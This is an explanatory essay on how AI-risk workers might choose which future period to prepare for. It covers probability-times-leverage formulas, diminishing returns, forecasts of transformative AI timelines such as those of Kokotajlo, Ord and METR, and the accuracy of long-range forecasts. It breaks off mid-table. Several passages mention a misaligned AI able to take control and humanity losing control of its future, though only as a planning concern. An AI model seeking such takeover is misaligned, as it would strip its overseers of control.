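# Criteria for choosing which future periods to prioritise when working on AI risk

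## The planning problem and the criteria proposed for it

People who work to reduce the risks of advanced AI have to decide which future period to prepare for. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or by being able to take control if it is misaligned (has aims that differ from those its makers intended). Nobody knows when it will arrive. Work that suits an arrival in 2028 differs from work that suits 2045, and money and time spent on one cannot be spent on the other. Since 2014 a small group of researchers, many close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), have proposed criteria for choosing.

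In late 2026, someone might have to choose between starting a two-year master's degree and starting a job in AI safety. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, they will finish the degree at about the time the chance to use it ends. If it arrives in 2045, the two years of study will be well spent, because seventeen years of better work will follow. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* rates such a degree as a fairly flexible investment that serves a future others will give more attention to anyway, but is valuable if nothing transformative happens before 2029. It rates research on a distant arrival lower, because the researcher must also guess at conditions of AI development that may be quite unlike today's.

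For some people, the date matters less than this suggests. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts personal fit first, arguing that finding the right path can easily make a bigger difference than matching the path to a median estimate (the date by which a person thinks arrival is as likely as not). That is sound advice for one applicant, but a funder with fifty applications still has to decide which futures to prioritise.

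A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AI will reach a stated milestone, which varies between writers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses fully automated AI research and development as its milestone. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines short, medium and long timelines as scenarios in which this milestone is reached by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, respectively. Below, the early period means the nearer span of years in which transformative AI might arrive and the late period means the further one, with no fixed year dividing them.

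Leverage is the expected good a unit of work does if the period it targets turns out to be the real one. It does not include the probability of that period, and it depends on the work as much as on the period. Forethought expects detailed plans built on today's techniques to be most valuable on short timelines, while outreach to high-school students, or support for a candidate in a junior political office, needs a decade or two to produce results.

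### When to work and what to aim at

A planner has to decide which period a piece of work should serve and, separately, when to do it. People often treat these as one decision because work for the early period has to happen soon. But work for the late period can happen now or later, and the best timing depends on the task.

Two examples in *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy, show how tasks aimed at roughly the same future can have different starting dates. Designing legal systems in which humans could live alongside superintelligent AI agents is work for a late stage, and the essay recommends postponing most of it because later researchers will have AI help and better information. How entities of vastly different scales could relate to each other in healthy ways may also matter only at a late stage. But the essay recommends that someone start on that question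 now, because it could require new theory and a lot of serial time (stages of thought that must follow one another, so adding people doesn't speed them up).

Planners have no such freedom with the early period, because work meant for an arrival in 2028 is useless for that purpose unless it is finished by then. This is why a preference for early-period work can rest on two different grounds, and *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives both. The first is that people see near risks better, which affects what the work achieves. The second is that only people alive now can act on near risks, whereas others can deal with later risks later, which affects whether anything is lost by waiting. A planner could accept either ground and reject the other.

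The literature began with the question of when to work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked how the benefit of work against existential risks (threats of human extinction or of permanent ruin) depends on its date. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, followed in 2015 with a report on allocating such work across time. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the separate question of which timelines to aim at in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020). His expected date for transformative AI had been moving closer, and he asked other forum users for their views, saying that he and his colleagues were very unsure which considerations mattered most or how they balanced. Two LessWrong and AI Impacts posts from early 2023 gave the criteria something like a standard form. Forethought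 reopened the argument in January 2026, and Ord has returned to it in *Broad Timelines*, where he asks how to plan wisely while taking the uncertainty about dates seriously.

### The short list

*When you plan according to your AI timelines ...*, which Jeffrey Ladish posted on 5 January 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, is the most compact statement of the criteria. It asks whether plans should centre on the median of all possible futures or on the median of those in which people succeed in aligning AI. Ladish's milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a general intelligence with significantly greater power to control events than human civilisation has. He gave it a 70% chance of arriving within twenty years. But he also thought that most futures that end well do so because people gained time, either by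 agreeing to hold off or by using a deliberately limited AI to negotiate a delay, and that in over 80% of them the gain would exceed five years. He therefore leaned towards planning around a date about thirty years away, but stressed that working to gain that time was itself urgent.

One reply opens with the word "Neither". It says that a planner should give a set of possible futures more weight if they are likelier or more tractable, and it offers four reasons why they might be more tractable. The criteria are therefore these:

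- the futures are more likely;
- the planner sees them more clearly;
- other actors will not be paying attention around the important events;
- the planner will have more influence in them;
- the chance of catastrophe is closer to 50%.

The reply then adds in brackets that somebody who focuses on the world of 2030 "can be deferring, not neglecting, work on 2040". Zach Stein-Perlman probably wrote the reply, since the same remark appears almost word for word a month later in his article *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), on the blog of the research group AI Impacts.

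Unlike the five criteria, the remark about 2040 concerns the order of events. If transformative AI does not arrive in 2030, a person who prepared for 2030 still has ten years to prepare for 2040, but a person who prepared for 2040 gets no second attempt if it arrives in 2030. How much this matters depends on how much of the work for later periods can wait. Forethought accepts that work for short timelines builds a research community that can move on to other problems, but says that some work for long timelines cannot be delayed without loss.

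The list is thin as an argument because it names considerations without saying how large they are. The longer article of February 2023, which is labelled exploratory, adds several items, among them personal fit, whether an analysis carries over to other futures, and the greater risk of non-AI catastrophes if AI takes longer. In ranking the considerations, Stein-Perlman tentatively puts short timelines among the biggest beyond probability, since he thinks nearer futures are easier to foresee, easier to affect and more neglected. He says the 50% criterion is among those that confuse him most, because he does not know the chance of success in the various futures. He also expects diminishing returns to studying any one future, so he wants the community as a whole to spread its attention.

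One participant in the LessWrong thread objected more bluntly, agreeing with the list in the abstract but not in practice, because people can reasonably estimate very few of the circumstances involved. The same person then conceded that decisions about health, money and skills need some timescale. Everybody in this debate reaches roughly the same conclusion. The inputs are poor, but a planner who declines to estimate them still chooses a period by choosing a job.

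### Probability times leverage

The criteria fit into one short formula:

value of a unit of work aimed at a period = probability of the period × leverage in that period

A participant in the LessWrong thread multiplied the probability of AGI in year *t* by the difference the planner can make to alignment in that year. Stein-Perlman similarly multiplies a world's probability by how much better it would go if one worked on it. Likelihood is the first factor in these products. A clear view of the period, neglect by others, influence and a chance of catastrophe near 50% all affect the second. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that the probability of each timeline has received far more attention than the impact people can have in it.

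Suppose, with invented figures, that the early period has a probability of 20% and the late period 60%, and that a unit of work does five units of good in the early period and one in the late. The early period scores 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the late period 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the early period scores higher even though the late period is three times as likely. The scores would be equal if leverage in the early period were only three times that in the late one. Only the ratios matter, so a planner can use the formula without defining a unit of good.

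It also settles Ladish's question, or at least shows what is wrong with it. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread proposed that, if *p* is the chance of catastrophe given AGI in some year, the leverage for that year should be *p* − *p*². This expression is largest at *p* = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A further participant explained the reasoning by comparing it to voting. A vote counts most in a close election, and effort is wasted on a future that is already lost or already safe.

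Now suppose the early and late periods are equally likely, with a 50% chance of catastrophe in the early one and 10% in the late one (again invented figures). A planner who looks only at futures that end well, as Ladish proposed, gives the late period 64% of the weight, because more of the good endings lie there. A planner with the same beliefs who uses *p* − *p*² gives the early period 74%, so the two criteria favour opposite periods. The objection in the reply was that conditioning on success favours the futures that need the least help, and that one might as well condition on failure, since those are the worlds that need the work. This seems right for decisions about where to direct effort. It doesn't mean that a planner should prepare for only one future that could go either way, since, as another participant pointed out, which futures those are depends on the strategy under consideration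 and on what everybody else does.

As Stein-Perlman acknowledges, the formula treats work as fully effective if its period occurs and worthless if it does not, which is true of hardly any research. Preparations for AGI in 2030 should be almost as useful in 2031. The formula omits transfer, the share of work aimed at one period that is still useful in another. If transfer is one half in both directions in the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.6, early-period work gains 0.3 from its use in the late period, and late-period work gains 0.5 from its use in the early one. The scores become 1.3 and 1.1, so the early period still scores higher, but by half the margin. With complete transfer, the two scores would be equal.

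### Why one more unit is worth less in a crowded period

Leverage depends heavily on how much other work a period gets. A convenient model is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If a doubling adds five percentage points, then going from 10 to 20 units of work adds five points, and so does going from 100 to 200, but the first step takes 10 extra units and the second takes 100.

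Adding one unit of work to 10 units raises the chance of success by about 0.69 percentage points, while adding it to 100 units raises the chance by about 0.07 percentage points. If the chance of success is *a* + *b* log₂ *T*, where *T* is total work and *b* is the gain from a doubling, then a small extra unit adds about 1.44 *b* / *T*. The value of an extra unit is therefore roughly inversely proportional to total work.

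The total for each period has to include work that nobody has done yet. A unit of effort aimed at 2045 adds to everything people will have done for that period by then, including work they put off until the 2030s. An early period ends before most of that work is done. Suppose the early period will have received 10 units of work by the time it matters and the late period 100, and that doubling the work is worth the same in both. The next unit of work is then worth as much for an early period with a probability of 5% as for a late period with a probability of 50%. Much of the case for aiming early depends on this comparison, which is only as reliable as the guess about the two totals and the assumption that doublings are worth the same.

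Returns cannot be logarithmic over the whole range, because a chance of success cannot exceed 100% and the logarithm falls without limit as total work approaches zero. The assumption holds at best over a middle range. It is also hard to reconcile with the 50% criterion. On a logarithmic curve the first units of work are the most valuable, however bleak the outlook, whereas *p* − *p*² gives little weight to a period that is nearly lost. Somebody who thinks the world would be unprepared for an early arrival may well believe that the early period is both neglected and close to hopeless. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% in the early period and 50% in the late one, *p* − *p*² makes early leverage about a fifth of late leverage. For a planner who multiplies the two effects, a tenfold advantage from neglect then shrinks to less than twofold.

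## How likely each period is, and which date should count

Probability is the first factor in the formula. To estimate it from published forecasts, a planner has to decide which milestone matters and where each period begins and ends, then work out how much of each forecast falls in each period.

### From a forecast to a weight

Ord does this in *Broad Timelines* (2026) with a forecast by Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The forecast was for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (top-expert AI, below). Ord divided it by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

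If the current term ends without the milestone, the planner drops the 28% and renormalises the other figures by dividing each by the remaining 72%.

| Period of arrival | Weight in 2026 | If the first term passes | If the second passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | | |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 33% | 65% |

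Someone choosing in 2026 should give the second term a probability of 35%, because there is a 28% chance that the milestone comes before that term begins. The 49% figure applies to someone choosing in 2029, if the milestone has not come by then.

Renormalising also assumes that by 2029 people will have learned only that the milestone has not arrived. They will know far more than that, and even that fact alone is evidence about which forecasters to believe. Suppose a planner trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 90% chance that the milestone arrives in the first term while the other gives 10%, for a combined estimate of 50%. If the term passes without the milestone, the planner's trust in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to 90%, and the weights for later terms should come mostly from that person's forecast.

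Giving a single year leaves out most of a forecast's uncertainty. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (the range that leaves a 10% chance at each end) ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks that people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five. Someone who treats 2030 as a deadline will reject any project that would produce results in January 2033, although on these figures it has a 37% chance of being in time.

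The median also doesn't give the probability of each period, which the formula uses. Two people can share a median of 2031 while one gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2029 and the other gives 40%. If a unit of work does five units of good when arrival comes before 2029, it scores 0.5 for the first person and 2.0 for the second.

Ord uses his own forecast to estimate the value of writing another book. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. So the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He had previously thought there was no longer time to write another one.

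### The case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks almost everyone's forecast should be about as wide as Kokotajlo's. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that their peers are very unlikely to understand the matter better than they do. He finds that unreasonable, particularly because the experts come from different fields and use rules of thumb that no single person can judge.

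Many of the experts' own forecasts are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable approach for a planner. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

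This is a good argument against narrow forecasts, but it gives little guidance on where the middle of a broad one should be. Weighting experts' forecasts equally assumes that the experts are equally good, and recent evidence suggests they are not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the middle of the forecast earlier, but not by much, because 18 months of progress is a limited test of anyone's ability to predict when AI might transform civilisation.

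Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that deferring to other experts doesn't lengthen his timelines by much. It widens his distribution but also raises his probability of a very early arrival.

Ord counts AI as transformative if, for example, it has made a takeover possible, doubled the rate of progress or made half of people permanently unemployable. Another reader objected that these examples differ a great deal and that people would argue for years over whether any of them had happened. Ord agreed that they are vague and that one could happen without the others, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose, which is to identify the date by which work must have had its effect. Someone who forecasts when 99% of remote jobs will be automated still has to work out how that relates to the deadline for solving alignment, and may get stuck on how hard the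 last 1% is.

Ord's reply seems right for choosing a career, where a year's vagueness matters little, but the gap between his three examples could be longer than that. One reader found it plausible that AI able to take over would arrive years after the other two. Another thought that by the time half of people were unemployable and the rate of progress had doubled, AI would be doing so much AI research that vastly more capable systems would soon follow. Ord's wording doesn't settle which date counts, because his definition joins the examples with "or", while his forecast is for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. The difference hardly matters if the second reader is right, but if the first is, Ord's median of 2038 could be years later than the first of the changes he wants people to prepare for.

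### Current forecasts and their milestones

The figures that Ord took from Kokotajlo are already out of date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their timelines as only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), although a reader of the project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%.

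Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from the AI company Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the main results (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

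On 10 November, five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave top-expert AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even 35% is higher than the 28% Ord reported for a date a year later.

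Lifland and colleagues' reasoning deserves some caution. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. For another estimate, they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the speed-up METR had found, which gave a median of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model had given a speed-up of this size by November less than a 4% chance. A model that gave such a low probability to what METR found may have errors that also affect the runs that matched, and they could not reach a firm conclusion about why it had failed.

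Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than short-timeline forecasts implied. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. The two findings could both be true, either because the companies differ or because a model can improve quickly on measurable tasks but more slowly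 on messy work. This disagreement is a good reason to keep some weight on the 2030s, but not to return to the August forecasts.

Other forecasters use other milestones. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He had once been more doubtful about the early years. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought most ways of reaching that milestone before 2028 required a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate may well have changed his forecast too.

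Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's dates for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" were more than four years apart. The longest timelines come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

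| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
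| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

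Averaging the dates in the last column would be misleading because they refer to different milestones. The two Metaculus dates come from different questions, and neither matches Ord's. Greenblatt's milestone and the superhuman AI researcher look similar, but a company could prefer an all-AI team to an all-human one while still getting useful work from humans alongside the AI. The superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive before full automation. Which of two forecasters gives the earlier date can also depend on the milestone. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter expected automated coding sooner than Eli Lifland did, but top-expert AI later.

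The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% median chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The panel's milestone is similar enough to top-expert AI to allow a rough comparison with Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The panel answered before METR's report, but the gap of more than twenty years between the two forecasts is too large to be explained by definitions, and most of it is probably real disagreement.

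### The date by which work must have had its effect

Even a perfect forecast of one milestone might give a planner the wrong deadline, because it can be a poor guide to the dates of others. Kokotajlo uses the term "point of no return" for the date after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome, and this can come before AI has visibly transformed anything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from other dates, including the date when AI has taken over AI research and the date of a visible takeover.

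People could lose influence early in several ways. If a company hands more of its research to AI, new models arrive sooner, and there is less time to check that each one is safe before it helps build the next. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. An agreement among American companies to slow down would then achieve much less, even though no milestone would have changed.

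Suppose influence ends a year before top-expert AI arrives, and a project is due to finish in January 2029. On the figures Ord took from Kokotajlo, there is a 28% chance that top-expert AI arrives before the project is finished. But the project will be too late if top-expert AI arrives before January 2030. If the 35% for the next term is spread evenly over its four years, the extra year adds almost nine percentage points, which raises the chance of being too late to about 37%.

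The length of this gap depends on who is doing the work. A researcher inside an AI company might still change a training run in its last weeks, whereas an academic whose papers take a year to find readers would have needed to start much earlier. The point of no return is also hard to recognise. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* records an OpenAI employee's reply that some people use such language to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of power.

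Important decisions can also come after the milestone. If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher, someone still has to decide whether to let it improve itself, and governments may be able to negotiate a halt. Ord expects transformative AI to seriously disrupt plans that mature after it arrives, but disrupted plans can still have value. A planner who cares about those later decisions could forecast their dates directly, instead of assuming that everything after the milestone is too late to influence.

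### How the weights can mislead

A period can look more likely just because it is longer. Kokotajlo's forecast gives the next presidential term 35%, the most of any term, and the current term 28%. But the current term had less than three years left when Ord wrote, and the next lasts four. The current term is therefore slightly more likely per year, at more than nine percentage points compared with less than nine for the next.

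The right length for a period depends on how long the work stays useful. A plan to test the safety of today's models may be useful for two years, so the planner should count only the probability in those two years, even if they call everything up to 2035 "early". For theoretical research that stays useful for fifteen years, the planner can count the probability in all fifteen.

Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implied superintelligence within a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own update and named METR's report as the biggest single source for it. Each of them may be right, but a planner who treats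 their forecasts as independent counts much of the same evidence several times.

If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation in this group, but it is surely high, and it was probably just as high when the same people agreed on later dates.

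The November forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development down, so the weight given to each period should also reflect the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone before 2028 if nobody slows down, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this. The early period's weight is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. For people campaigning for a pause, this weight isn't fixed, because they are trying to move probability from the early period to the late one. The formula doesn't count that shift as a benefit, so their work has to be valued by comparing a world with the delay to a world without it.

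The last danger is that people choose the date they prefer. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. He fears that government ministers will treat AI the same way once they hear how uncertain the dates are. People who work on AI risk can do this too. Someone who wants to write a doctoral thesis can cite Ord's median, and someone who wants to drop everything for a campaign can cite the November forecasts. This is harder for a planner who writes down a probability for each period before looking at the options, and then uses the same figures for every decision.

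## How well the needs of each period can be foreseen

A planner can give a period the right probability and still do work that turns out not to be needed then. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in 2014. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, and who may then learn that another risk was greater, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy work mattered more. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she left more to luck than she had to, because she could have done the work later with better information.

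Ord guessed that specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. His estimate covers more than poor foresight, whereas Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model gives foresight its own numerical factor. Early research may address the wrong risk, address the right risk in the wrong way, duplicate what others would have done, or take far more effort than it would with later tools. Only the first two are clearly failures to foresee what a period will need. If all four reasons contributed equally to a tenfold reduction, each would leave about 56% of the value, so the first two alone would leave about a third.

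The guess also concerned a longer wait than most planners now face. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he was thinking about research done 25 to 35 years early. If research loses the same share of its value each year and keeps a tenth after 30 years, it keeps half after nine years, the time from 2026 to 2035. The loss may be greater because AI is changing faster than it was in 2014, but the estimate of a tenth does not apply to a nine-year wait.

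### Aiming near and waiting

Nearsightedness is a reason to aim today's specific work at near periods and to leave specific work on far periods until they are closer.

A funder might give the early period a 20% chance of occurring and the late period 60%. A well-informed grant does one unit of good if its period occurs, but a grant made now for the late period does only a tenth of a unit, because the funder doesn't yet know what to fund. On these invented figures, the expected value of a grant made now is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the early period and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the late period. If the funder instead saves the money and makes a well-informed late-period grant in 2033, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The funder should therefore support neither project this year if the work can wait and money is as useful in 2033 as it is now.

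A researcher can't save this year's working hours. If she does specific research at all, she should work on the early period, at 0.20, rather than the late period, at 0.06. She and the funder should act differently even though they have the same beliefs about the future and foresee the late period equally poorly.

### What a planner would need to know about 2028 and 2035

In 2026 Ord compared a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 with one in which it arrives in 2035. He expects the broad outlines of 2028 to resemble today's, and mentions the US president, the major players and the main technologies. The table extends that expectation to public opinion, which he doesn't discuss for 2028.

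| What the planner must foresee | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | The same major companies | Perhaps different companies, if a bubble bursts and takes out the overextended early leaders |
| Leading countries | Much as now | China may be ahead on chips, because export controls pushed it to build its own industry, or may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest supply |
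| Training methods | The same main technologies | Major changes are likely (nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models) |
| Governments | The same US president | A president elected in 2032 |
| Public opinion | Much as now | Perhaps very strong feelings about AI after double-digit unemployment, which would allow very different regulation |

Ord adds that people who warn about AI risk may have lost influence by 2035 if many years of warnings have passed without a transformation. He therefore advises those who take 2035 seriously to avoid claims that would discredit them if the transformation takes longer, to compromise less with the current leaders of companies and governments, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

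These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and how much they matter depends on how many of them a plan relies on. Suppose a plan needs five conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding in 2028 and a 60% chance in 2035. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59% in 2028 and 8% in 2035. A plan that needs only one condition still has a 60% chance in 2035, so declining foresight hurts detailed plans more than simple ones. In practice, conditions tend to fail together, so the detailed plan's chances would fall less sharply than in this example.

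### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, for example because a company builds it soon with current methods. The word comes from nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election if it were held today.

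Karnofsky's own nearcast is about a fictional company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its AI on many kinds of task by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, either because it is well ahead of its rivals or because they are about as cautious. The rest of the world has changed little. With these assumptions in place, Karnofsky can ask what Magma should do and which work today would help it most.

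Karnofsky sees three advantages in this exercise. The answers give planners a starting point, which they can adjust for each way a later world would differ. The exercise also concentrates on futures in which people will have the least time to react, so thinking in advance should help most. And planners can repeat it every few years and learn from how their answers change, although he doesn't claim this is good feedback.

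He also expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. One reader objected to the name because nowcasting has a record of success and quick feedback, and nearcasting has neither. This seems a fair objection to trusting a nearcast's conclusions, but a weaker one to using a nearcast as a first draft, since a planner who starts from 2035 has to guess many more details.

### Forecasts of world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years

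If later periods are harder to foresee, forecasts for more distant dates should be less accurate. This is hard to test on old predictions because they were often worded too imprecisely to judge, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses better data. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The outcomes were known by 2022.

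Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change.

| Years ahead | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: no-change rule | Borders: forecasters | Borders: no-change rule |
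|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

On both subjects, the forecasters' error was more than twice as large for 25-year forecasts as for 5-year ones, as expected if forecasters are nearsighted. But the no-change rule also did worse over longer spans, because more changes in 25 years than in 5. On borders, the forecasters' error was between about half and two-thirds of the rule's error at every time span, and their advantage had hardly shrunk at 25 years.

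Accuracy also depended on the subject. Forecasters did slightly worse at predicting border changes over 5 years than changes in nuclear status over 10, although about one in ten of the possible changes happened in each case. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. One possible explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why borders move. For AI, this suggests that planners might be able to foresee the supply of computing power further ahead than the politics of regulation.

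The study probably makes long-range foresight look better than it would be for AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. They also gave the forecasters a list of countries and events, whereas someone planning for 2035 has to work out which questions to ask. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and more time might have improved their answers.

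Tournaments that cover shorter periods can't show how accuracy changes over decades, but they can test whether expertise helps. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, about three years later.

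### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They turned each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario, and found an overall pace of about 65%.

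That figure depends on how they averaged. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so they averaged within categories first. They also graded their own predictions, though readers can check many of the numbers. For example, they expected AI to score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

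If a forecast misjudges the pace of progress by a constant proportion, its timing error grows the further ahead the event is. If progress runs at 65% of the expected pace, an event forecast for nine months ahead arrives about five months late, and one forecast for five years ahead arrives more than two and a half years late.

The 65% figure doesn't include what may be the most important mistake for planners. *AI 2027* put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate that the lead among the top American companies was 0 to 2 months. With a lead that short, a company that planned to use it to make its AI safer would have very little time to do so. Karnofsky's Magma could wait 6 to 24 months only if its rivals were about as cautious as it was.

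A larger group of 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. They were recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media of the AI Digest project, and were mostly early in their careers and expected powerful AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median answers.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
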